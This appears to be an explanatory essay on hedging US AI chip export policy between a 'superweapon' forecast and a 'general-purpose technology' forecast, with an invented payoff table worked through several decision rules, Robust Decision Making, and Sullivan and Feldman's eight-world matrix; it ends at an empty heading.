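# Hedging national AI strategy when advanced AI may be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology

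## Two expectations of advanced AI and the choice they pose

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and the United States has more say than any other country over who receives them. Much of American AI strategy therefore consists of deciding which states may buy the chips, which may only use them over a network, and which get neither. Each decision depends on a forecast of what advanced AI will be like. If the most advanced AI works like a decisive weapon, a government that shares chips may arm the state that later dominates it. But if AI works like electricity, a government that withholds chips gives up markets and allies for a lead that soon stops mattering. Well-informed people disagree about which forecast is right, and officials have to grant or refuse licences before they can know.

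### Chips, compute and models

An AI model is a program that learns from examples. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, lists three ingredients: algorithms (the methods by which the program finds patterns), data (the text, code and images it learns from) and computing power, or compute.

During training, the developer's computers work through the data and adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights encode everything the model can do, so a thief who copies them can run and modify the model without paying for the training. Running a finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks is called inference. It also takes compute, but it can often use less advanced chips than training needs.

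The usual chip for both jobs is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games. GPUs suit AI because they perform huge numbers of calculations at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that few firms can make them because each contains billions of tiny transistors, must be made in some of the world's most sophisticated factories, and depends on high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. American firms lead in design, Taiwan is central to production, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold other key positions in the supply chain. A handful of friendly governments can therefore decide together who gets the best chips.

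Chips are also easier to police than the other ingredients, because officials can count them and trace shipments, whereas people can share an algorithm across borders just by talking. In 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, and the debate since then has been about how far to extend that policy and to whom.

### The superweapon expectation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a superweapon in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once there is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, a country can run billions of these systems as scientists and engineers, day and night. If they worked on military research, they could make a century of progress in less than a decade.

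Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive such a lead could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself quickly. In his account, nuclear weapons would not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers.

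In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the word "superweapon" and distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent still worked. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might provide this advantage. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize that deterrent, leaving rivals subject to one state's will. They reject comparing AI to electricity because it plays down the danger, and compare it instead to nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

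In their account, a feedback loop leads to a strategic monopoly. Suppose one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if research overall is only ten times faster than before, a decade of AI development takes a year, and a rival who started slightly behind ends the year far behind.

The argument depends on that loop. The Gulf War figures show the effect of decades of technological advantage in battle, but they don't show that a year's lead in AI would produce decades of advantage in fielded weapons. Somebody has to build, test and deploy what AI invents, and Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow this down.

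Aschenbrenner therefore favors denying advanced AI to rivals. He argues that the United States should guard its laboratories against theft, build its largest computing clusters at home and "not in dictatorships that offer easy money", and keep its controls on chips. A lead would provide safety as well as power, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, which a country only two months ahead could not do. Washington would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits only after American victory was certain, and in return they would have to accept rules against proliferation.

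Hendrycks and colleagues start from much the same forecast but recommend a different policy. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly would sabotage the project, by hacking its data centres or, at the extreme, bombing them. They expect this threat to deter great powers from attempting a monopoly. They would treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They also dismiss the opposite policy, selling chips to whoever can pay, as neither credible nor coherent. A government can therefore expect AI to become a superweapon and still doubt that getting ahead of China is the way to survive it.

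### The general-purpose expectation

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis with 35 years in the technology business, attacks the idea of a decisive advantage in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026). Graylin argues that AI has no finish line because progress is continuous and competitors copy it, and notes that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. By Graylin's figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Chinese models released early in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use across an economy.

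The best support for this view is historical. Electricity raised productivity greatly, but only after factory owners reorganised their factories around it, which took decades. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, quoted in *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), found that general-purpose technologies have shifted the balance of power in ways that were "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". Britain tried to keep its textile machinery to itself during the Industrial Revolution, but this mostly shrank the market for its own manufacturers.

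Graylin extends the argument to war. An American military vendor can wait more than 12 months for the accreditation that national security work requires, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. If armies are that slow to adopt new models, a lead of a few months in the laboratory gives little advantage in the field. Aschenbrenner says little about this delay, which is probably the strongest point against a sudden superweapon. However, a government that believed it was months from losing a war might well speed up accreditation.

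The narrowing gap between models is weaker evidence because it shows only that leads have been short so far, and believers in the feedback loop expect the loop to lengthen them. Not everyone expects the gap to keep closing, either. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the gap through 2027.

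This reasoning usually leads to a policy of diffusion. Graylin would limit export controls to genuine military threats and weapons of mass destruction, and have American companies compete for users everywhere, including by offering freely downloadable models. He concedes that controls could gain time if a war came.

But not everyone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology favours diffusion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, call AI a "general-purpose enabling capability" and consider treating it as a class of weapons a category error. They still want the United States to deny it to China and China's allies "as broadly as possible". They reason that if national strength depends on industrial inputs, a country should hold on to the inputs it controls, and they cite estimates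 that the present chokepoints will last five to ten years. As a warning about sharing, they point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

Graylin disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg more about China than about the technology. Graylin sees China as a competitor with which the United States can do business and discuss safety, while Dodge and Hochberg see it as an adversary that will cheat on any agreement. A government's forecast about AI therefore determines only part of its policy. A government can supply chips to partners while denying them to rivals, provided the partners do not pass them on.

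### What each policy costs if the forecast is wrong

If Washington practises denial and AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, American firms lose foreign sales and their customers turn to other suppliers. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow. Saudi Arabia, unable to buy all the American chips it wanted, expanded its ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and put $400 million into the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. Governments denied American technology may also stop cooperating on AI safety.

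The downside of denying customers advanced chips depends on whether they can buy from a second supplier. In 2024 China could not make enough advanced chips for its own use, so a refused customer had few other places to buy them. Customers gain alternatives as Chinese production grows, and denial may speed that growth. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which wants the sales, argues that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that in the same week Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took the other side and said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

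If Washington spreads chips widely and AI turns out to be a superweapon, large data centres will stand in countries whose interests only partly match American ones. Those countries' governments could steal model weights from them; Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–2015 from much further away. They could also seize the data centres, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. More states would enter the race, and each would have less room for careful testing.

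Chips meant for partners can also reach rivals. Huang told congressional investigators in December 2026, "I don't dispute that there is smuggling" (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026). But he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to redirect them to China.

Both mistakes are hard to reverse. A government can lift a ban in a day, but customers who have built their businesses on a Chinese cloud service will not switch back so quickly. Chips already installed abroad stay there, and nobody can recall stolen weights. An unnecessary ban loses income and influence, but failing to restrict a superweapon could mean losing national security altogether, so someone who sees only a modest chance of a superweapon may still favour denial.

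### From three camps in 2024 to policy in December 2026

Winter-Levy described the Washington debate in December 2024, after dozens of interviews with companies, officials and scholars in the United States and abroad. Supporters of *control* wanted to keep the most advanced AI within a small club of close allies, which would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of *diffusion* wanted American technology in foreign markets before Chinese firms arrived. Supporters of control often expected abrupt breakthroughs within a few years, while supporters of diffusion often expected AI to spread gradually over decades.

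A strategy of *leverage* fell between them and treated chips as something to bargain with. A country that wanted chips might have to protect model weights against theft, report accidents, or drop its Huawei equipment. Some advocates would have asked for concessions unrelated to AI, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations. The outgoing Biden administration leaned this way. It had approved a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, with security conditions.

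Using chips as leverage avoids relying entirely on one forecast, but Washington needs a good estimate of what the chips are worth to the buyer. If it asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor favours, and if it asks for too much, the buyer turns to China. Bargaining also takes time, and Microsoft complained about the wait for its G42 licences. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, later pressed the Trump administration to run its own export programme as statecraft, rather than as a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway.

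As of December 2026, the United States follows a policy of qualified denial towards China. It considers licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Since 19 November it has also required licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Its policy towards partners is diffusion, most recently through an agreement to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in November in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

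### Deep uncertainty

Governments often make decisions when they roughly know the odds, as when they insure against floods. Chip policy is harder because it involves deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the odds of the outcomes or how actions lead to them. Aschenbrenner and Graylin put very different odds on a decisive advantage. Graylin also expects that denying China chips will hasten its independence, while Dodge and Hochberg expect strict enforcement to prolong the American hold on the supply.

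The Federation of American Scientists identified three broad views of where AI is going, based on workshops with more than 300 participants. In the "mirage" view, today's systems are overhyped and will stay limited, and the danger is wasted capital and tools that do not work. In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but spreads through institutions over decades, as steam and electricity did. In the "autonomous power" view, AI systems will far exceed human ability, perhaps within years, and may escape control. The last two views correspond roughly to the general-purpose and superweapon worlds, except that people who hold the autonomous power view worry about the machines themselves as well as the state that owns them. The report treats the mirage view mainly as a caution against hype and bases its analysis on the other two.

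More evidence may not lead the camps to agree soon, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. Some extrapolate from test scores, while others look at failed deployments and slow adoption. They also compare AI to different precedents, from cryptocurrency to electricity to biological evolution, which lead them to expect different things.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. This is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI is a mirage. Dodge and Hochberg concluded that a single company could now produce offensive cyber capability beyond the reach of states. Graylin noted that a publicly available OpenAI model soon performed as well on security tests, and concluded that any such advantage is temporary. Both readings fit the facts, but they support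 opposite export policies.

The federation advises asking of any policy, "What would we do if we are wrong?" Some measures make sense whichever of several camps is right, including better testing of AI systems, more openness about what they can do, and more technical staff in government. Chip exports are harder to settle this way. An official with a licence application from Riyadh or Singapore has to approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, and needs a way to choose without waiting for the camps to agree on how likely each outcome is.

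## Choosing without agreed odds: a worked decision

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, has several rules for an official in this position. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes what happens when everyone instead picks the forecast they find more convincing and acts on it. He calls the result "dueling certitudes": analysts start from different assumptions and reach contradictory predictions, each without admitting doubt. Manski wants governments to consider every theory that fits the evidence and choose without declaring one of them true. Expected value, a common decision rule, needs odds for each forecast, but maximin, minimax regret and satisficing do not.

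### A table of invented payoffs

Suppose a friendly Gulf state that also does business with China applies for a large shipment of advanced chips. Washington can refuse (deny), sell the chips outright (diffuse), or let the state's companies use the chips remotely while an American operator keeps the hardware and can cut off access (rent). The table scores each choice from 0 to 100 by how well it turns out for the United States. Nobody has measured anything like these scores, so they are invented, only to show how the rules work.

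| Option | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 80 | 30 |
| Diffuse | 0 | 90 |
| Rent | 55 | 75 |

Denial and diffusion each do well in one world and badly in the other, and diffusion is the riskier of the two. Renting keeps most of the customer's business but gives up some of the lead. It is second best in both worlds, so an official who knew which world was coming would never choose it.

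### What each rule selects

Expected value is the standard rule when people know the odds. The official multiplies each payoff by the chance of its world and adds the two products. If p is the chance of a superweapon world, then 1 − p is the chance of a general-purpose technology world, and the options are worth:

- Deny: 80p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 50p
- Diffuse: 0p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 90p
- Rent: 55p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 20p

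Diffusion and renting tie when 90 − 90p = 75 − 20p, which gives p = 15/70, or about 0.21. Renting and denial tie when 75 − 20p = 30 + 50p, which gives p = 45/70, or about 0.64. Diffusion is therefore best when p is below 0.21, renting between 0.21 and 0.64, and denial above 0.64.

On these payoffs, an official who puts the chance of a superweapon at 30 percent and a colleague who puts it at 60 percent should both rent, despite their sharp disagreement about AI. People whose estimates are further apart will still disagree about the policy. At p = 0.9, denial is worth 75 and renting 57, so someone as confident as Aschenbrenner would probably see the hedge as a serious mistake. At p = 0.1, diffusion is worth 81 and renting 73, so someone as confident as Graylin would see the hedge as a fairly minor mistake.

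Under maximin, the official considers only the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 30 for denial, 0 for diffusion and 55 for renting, so the official chooses renting. The statistician Leonard Savage called this rule "ultrapessimistic", and a small change to the table shows why. Suppose the superweapon world goes badly whatever Washington does, with payoffs of 12 for denial, 10 for renting and 8 for diffusion. Maximin now favours denial, even though denial scores only two points more than renting in that world and 45 points less in the general-purpose world.

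Savage's alternative, from 1951, was minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given world and what the best option for that world would have yielded. The best payoffs in the original table are 80 in the superweapon world and 90 in the general-purpose world. Subtracting from those gives:

| Option | Regret, superweapon world | Regret, general-purpose technology world | Maximum regret |
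|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Diffuse | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rent | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is renting. In the altered table, where Washington's choice makes little difference in the superweapon world, the official would choose diffusion instead.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules on a problem of the same shape, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. They drew the six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by worst cost and 0.329 when choosing by worst regret. The improvement is small, and results from random costs are weak evidence about decisions in which one outcome is a catastrophe.

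Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting a standard and accepting an option that meets it. If the standard is 50 in both worlds, only renting passes. At 30, denial also passes, and at 60 nothing does. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) points out that people use the word for different procedures. Simon's satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, so an official with a standard of 30 who looked at denial first would choose it. Many analysts of deep uncertainty prefer *robust* satisficing, in which the official compares all the options and takes the one that is good enough across the widest range of futures. With either procedure, somebody has to decide what the country can live with, because no calculation will settle it.

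### When the hedge fails

Renting does well here because the table puts its payoff in the superweapon world at 55, the number a sceptic would challenge first. Rented chips may be enough to train a dangerous model, or the Gulf state's companies may pass their access on to a rival. If the payoff is r, renting's regret in that world is 80 − r. Denial's maximum regret is 60, so renting beats denial on minimax regret only if r is above 20. To beat denial on maximin, r must be above 30, because denial never yields less than 30.

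With these numbers, renting also loses its expected-value advantage if its lower payoff is 20. Its expected value is then 75 − 55p, and all three options tie at p = 3/7 (about 0.43), where each is worth about 51. At any other p, either denial or diffusion is better.

The table also gives a point the same value in both worlds. Suppose one point in the superweapon world is worth k points in the other. Renting's regret in the superweapon world becomes 25k, which passes denial's 60 once k exceeds 2.4. Someone who thinks the country would lose its independence if it lost to a superweapon could easily put k at 10. The two camps can use minimax regret without agreeing on the odds, but they still have to argue about how much a point is worth in each world.

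A compromise can also fail as a hedge. Suppose Washington sells the Gulf state half the chips it wants, and this half-denial yields 10 in the superweapon world and 45 in the general-purpose world, because the data centre is still large enough to tempt a thief and the customer still turns to Huawei for the rest. The regrets are 70 and 45, so half-denial does worse than denial on both maximum regret (70 against 60) and worst payoff (10 against 30).

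The average of the payoffs from denial and diffusion would have been 40 and 60 in the two worlds, with a maximum regret of 40. Half-denial does much worse than that because, on these numbers, half the restriction provides an eighth of the protection and half the chips bring a quarter of the commercial gain. An official therefore has to check a proposed hedge in each world separately, since being halfway between two policies is no evidence that it works.

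### Robust Decision Making

A two-column table leaves out most of what makes the real decision hard, including uncertainty about how soon Chinese chipmakers will catch up, how often inspectors will notice smuggling and how quickly AI will speed up its own development. These uncertainties can combine into thousands of possible futures. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for testing a plan against them by computer.

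RDM grew out of arguments at RAND, an American research organisation, about the use of combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. Around 2000, RAND researchers turned that idea into a method. Analysts run a model many times to learn what follows from each set of assumptions, without claiming to know which set is true.

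Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, illustrate the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had planned to raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, without considering climate change. RAND helped it to reconsider the plan from 2007, in four steps:

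1. Frame the choice. The people with a stake in the decision agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The agency counted its plan as a failure in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20 percent above the best estimate.
2. Run the plan through many futures. RAND used 200, which differed in climate, in social and economic conditions and in how well the agency carried out its own plan. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.
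3. Find the conditions under which it fails. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least a 3 percent drop in the water seeping into aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the agency expected.
4. Revise the plan, weigh the cost of the changes and test it again. If the agency kept the same near-term actions but checked supply against demand every five years, and stepped in when the gap grew too large, failures fell to about 30. It chose to do this and also to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water, which brought failures down to 25.

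Nearly all the improvement came from checking and correcting the plan rather than from the extra investment. The equivalent for chips would be an export policy with stated triggers for tightening or loosening it. But a trigger is useful only if the government can still act when its conditions are met. An American operator can cut off a customer who rents chips from it, but not a customer who already owns the chips.

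The water agency had one simulation that everyone was willing to use, but analysts can run several when experts disagree about the model itself. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy for *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They worked out the best emissions policy for each model, then tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with all 100 models treated as equally likely, ended them nearly 30 years later.

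The most robust climate policy was therefore close to one end of the range. About 80 percent of the candidate policies took until after 2050 to reach zero. The robust policy was near the end because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times the regret of emitting that much too little. If mistakes about AI are similarly lopsided, the robust chip policy may also be near an extreme, as the calculation with k suggested.

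No full RDM study of chip exports appears to exist as of December 2026. RAND lists water, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses the method, and *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) argues for organising American security planning around robust decisions. A likely obstacle is that no model connecting chip exports to national power is nearly as good as models of river basins. Running several disputed models side by side would help, but researchers would first have to build them.

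### Dependence on the options listed

Critics of minimax regret have complained since the 1950s that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. If renting yielded only 30 in the superweapon world and the rest of the original table stayed the same, renting's maximum regret would be 50. That is below denial's 60, so renting would be the choice. Now consider adding a total embargo, covering allies too, that yields 100 in the superweapon world and 0 in the general-purpose world. The best payoff in the superweapon world rises from 80 to 100, which raises renting's maximum regret to 70. Denial's stays at 60 and the embargo's is 90, so denial becomes the choice.

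Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this. In the example, an official who wanted denial could get it by putting the embargo on the list. They also note that the rule can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when an official compares them two at a time. (This takes at least three worlds, so it cannot happen in the table above.)

Problems like this are inherent in choosing without odds. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking conditions acts as if they had assigned a probability to each future. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any decision rule that doesn't imply such probabilities will sometimes break one of those conditions.

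In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski sees no sound reason to dismiss minimax regret for its sensitivity to the list of options, since the rule can generally still lead to an undominated choice. An option is undominated if no alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This defence will not satisfy someone who has just watched a colleague add an embargo to the list, because denial and renting are both undominated and the argument was about which to choose.

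Only some new options can cause this problem. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces the condition that minimax regret violates with a weaker one, under which new options do not change the choice among the old ones as long as, in every world, some old option is still among the best. Half-denial is best in neither world, so adding it cannot affect the choice between denial and renting. The embargo can, because it is the best option in the superweapon world. Officials can therefore limit their scrutiny to proposals that would beat every existing option in at least one world, and ask whether the government could really carry them out.

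In the original table, where renting yields 55 and 75, adding options could not change the choice from renting to denial or diffusion. Even if new options scored a perfect 100 in both worlds, renting's maximum regret would be 45, and denial's would be at least 60. A new option could still beat renting, but then it would belong on the list.

### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

The objection to robust methods is that choosing which futures to test reintroduces the unsupported odds these methods are supposed to avoid. Suppose an analyst lists five futures, four of them variants of the general-purpose world, and weights them equally. That amounts to setting p at 0.2, which gives diffusion the best expected value. If four of the five are variants of the superweapon world instead, p is 0.8 and denial has the best expected value.

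Robust satisficing has the same problem because it measures the range of futures in which an option is good enough. With a standard of 60, diffusion passes in four of the first analyst's five futures and denial passes in one, but the second analyst's list reverses the result. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that any such measure works like spreading probability evenly over the futures.

Evidence from the Colorado River suggests that this matters in practice. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compares four ways of sampling future river conditions: around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and across a range wide enough to cover the other three. The ranking of water users by robustness changed with the sampling method.

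The choice of futures in security planning is also political. Popper describes how the American military services negotiate an official set of scenarios and then resist reopening it, since a new scenario might weaken the case for one service's programmes. If the Commerce Department and the Pentagon had to approve a list of AI futures jointly, they could easily resist changing it for similar reasons.

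Adding three more copies of the general-purpose world would not change the minimax-regret choice, because only each option's largest regret counts. But adding a single extreme future can change it. If the tenants leaked so much that renting yielded 10 while denial still yielded 80, renting's maximum regret would become 70, and denial would be the minimax-regret choice however unlikely that future was. Anderson and Zachary see this as replacing arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

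Mogensen and Thorstad offer defenders of robustness a partial answer that applies when analysts test a plan against many sets of odds. If the evidence is too thin for any one set to be correct, analysts can measure how many sets favour the plan without assigning each set a probability, because that would be the probability that the set is correct, and none is. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this will persuade everyone, and it does not help when analysts count futures instead, since exactly one future will come true.

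RDM's practical answer is to judge the odds openly, at the end. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. In the invented table, an official who rents is acting as if the chance of a superweapon lies between 0.21 and 0.64, and a critic can dispute that range directly. This concedes most of the objection, since probability still matters, but officials can choose without first settling on a single number.

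### Rivals who react

Anderson and Zachary assume that the decision leaves the scenarios unchanged, though they acknowledge that some decisions make particular futures more likely. Export controls may well be such decisions. Unlike the river a water agency plans for, China can respond to American export rules by building its own chips, renting computing power through third countries or stealing models. The payoff in each box of the table, and even the value of p, could therefore depend on what Washington does.

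Analysts can partly address this by treating other people's responses as one more uncertainty. RAND did so in 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues instead varied that compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and Congress renewed it.

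The same can be done with the chip table by adding a third column, for a superweapon world in which China reacts strongly. Denial spurs China to build its own chips, so its payoff there is 60 instead of 80. Under renting, China gains access to the chips through the Gulf state's companies, and the payoff drops from 55 to 15. Diffusion stays at 0. The new column's regrets are 0 for denial, 45 for renting and 60 for diffusion. Across all three columns, renting's maximum regret is 45 and denial's is still 60. Renting therefore wins on minimax regret even though its payoff has fallen below 20, because China's reaction lowers denial's payoff too and so limits renting's regret. But denial now wins on maximin, with a worst payoff of 30 against renting's 15.

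The two rules now disagree, and the choice between them depends partly on what sort of rival China is. Maximin makes most sense against an opponent whose every gain is the other side's loss, because such an opponent will choose the most damaging response. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as close to that kind of opponent. The China that Graylin describes would often pass up the most damaging response because it would hurt China too.

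## Testing one policy in eight futures: Sullivan and Feldman's matrix

Officials who lack a good computer model of chip exports can still test a policy against a written list of futures. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) provide one in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs in January. Jake Sullivan was National Security Adviser when the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government before going to law school. They argue that people who sound certain about AI policy usually rely on an unstated assumption about the future. For example, people who want to put everything into the most advanced models assume that rivals will struggle to copy them, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume that rivals will copy them easily.

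### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman sort futures by whether AI will become superintelligent, how hard it will be to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems.

Superintelligence, in their sense, can also improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI. It is bounded because progress reaches limits, at least for a while, and jagged because its abilities are uneven. For example, a system might be superb at mathematics but struggle with judgment or physical tasks.

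Catching up is easy if rivals can steal a model's weights, train good models on older chips, or train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one (distillation). It is hard if the best AI depends on things that are difficult to reproduce, such as the newest chips, unusual datasets and experienced staff. Sullivan and Feldman treat a permanent lead as the extreme case of "hard" and do not assume it will happen.

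If China is racing, it funds enormous training runs and competing laboratories. Otherwise, it concentrates on putting existing AI to use and occasionally releases a large model, partly to provoke the United States into spending more on the frontier.

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight numbered worlds, one for each combination of answers. The table shows their advice for each world on chip export controls and on spreading American AI abroad.

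| World | Conditions | Chip export controls | Diffusion abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Tighten at every layer of the supply chain, "to the limits of enforceability" | No advice |
| Two | Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | No advice | Give allies and partners secure access, selectively |
| Three | Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise useful for buying time | Compete on deployment worldwide if China has good chips of its own |
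| Four | Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | No advice | Spread American systems before cheap Chinese ones arrive |
| Five | Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China racing | Keep them to slow China, but do not hinder deployment abroad | Spread American and allied systems quickly |
| Six | Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China not racing | No advice | Welcome partners, put safety before speed, keep critical elements at home |
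| Seven | Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China racing | Less benefit; in extreme cases they may undermine diffusion | Make it a core part of foreign policy, with public finance and widely licensed models |
| Eight | Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China not racing | No advice | Make American and allied systems the default for global industry |

The case for export controls is strongest in World One and weakest in World Seven, where China could get around them by quickly replicating American technology. In World Three, the value of controls depends on why copying is easy. Withholding American chips achieves almost nothing if China makes good ones of its own, but if it copies by distillation or theft, it may still be short of chips, and controls can slow it down.

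Sullivan and Feldman give no advice on export controls in the four worlds where China is not racing. Perhaps they assume that China would have less use for the best chips there. But they expect that in World Two, China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they warn that in World Four, China might be racing in secret. China would still have any chips it had bought before it started racing. Their reasoning therefore seems to favour keeping some controls in those worlds too.

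Diffusion has wider support. Sullivan and Feldman recommend some form of it in six worlds, and in World Three they expect competition to shift towards it if China has its own chips. The exception is World One, which they consider one of the most dangerous. They say little about who should own the hardware. They worry that some American companies want to do their largest training runs overseas, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser, yet in World Seven they would use public money to help build data centres abroad. The essay gives no figure or rule for deciding how many chips Saudi Arabia may buy.

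### Powerful AI that is easy to copy

The superweapon world combines very powerful AI with a lead that rivals cannot close, as in the extreme versions of Worlds One and Two. The general-purpose technology world usually combines more limited AI with easy copying, as in Worlds Seven and Eight. Because the matrix treats power and ease of copying separately, it includes combinations that people overlook when they argue about whether AI is more like a weapon or like electricity. A February 2026 OpenAI paper on international security similarly separates the capabilities that upset deterrence from the routes by which an advantage spreads to others.

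In World Three, AI is extremely powerful and everyone soon has it. Denial works only briefly, if at all. Diffusion does not solve the main problem either, because a partner with American AI still faces hostile states, and perhaps terrorists, with something equivalent. Sullivan and Feldman would concentrate on resilience, preparing computer networks, infrastructure, public health and the armed forces to withstand attacks that use AI. They would also keep up research at the frontier, because falling behind even briefly could leave the country exposed. But they see little security value in a single national champion, because others would quickly copy whatever it built. Private investors might lose interest for the same reason.

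This combination is plausible. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (February 2026), Sullivan said that American laboratories complain about distillation, and he called easy catch-up "a totally credible scenario". An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow closely. Both judgments extrapolate from present models, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that can rapidly improve itself.

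The matrix also helps with the argument over Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Dodge and Hochberg's point was about power and Graylin's was about copying, so both points can be right. Together they describe a small-scale version of World Three, where neither broad denial nor wide diffusion would fix the security flaws the model found.

World Five is the reverse case, in which AI has limits but is hard to copy. Sullivan and Feldman recommend both denial and diffusion in this world, with controls to slow China and rapid deployment everywhere else. The United States has roughly this mix of policies in December 2026.

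### Planning from a base case

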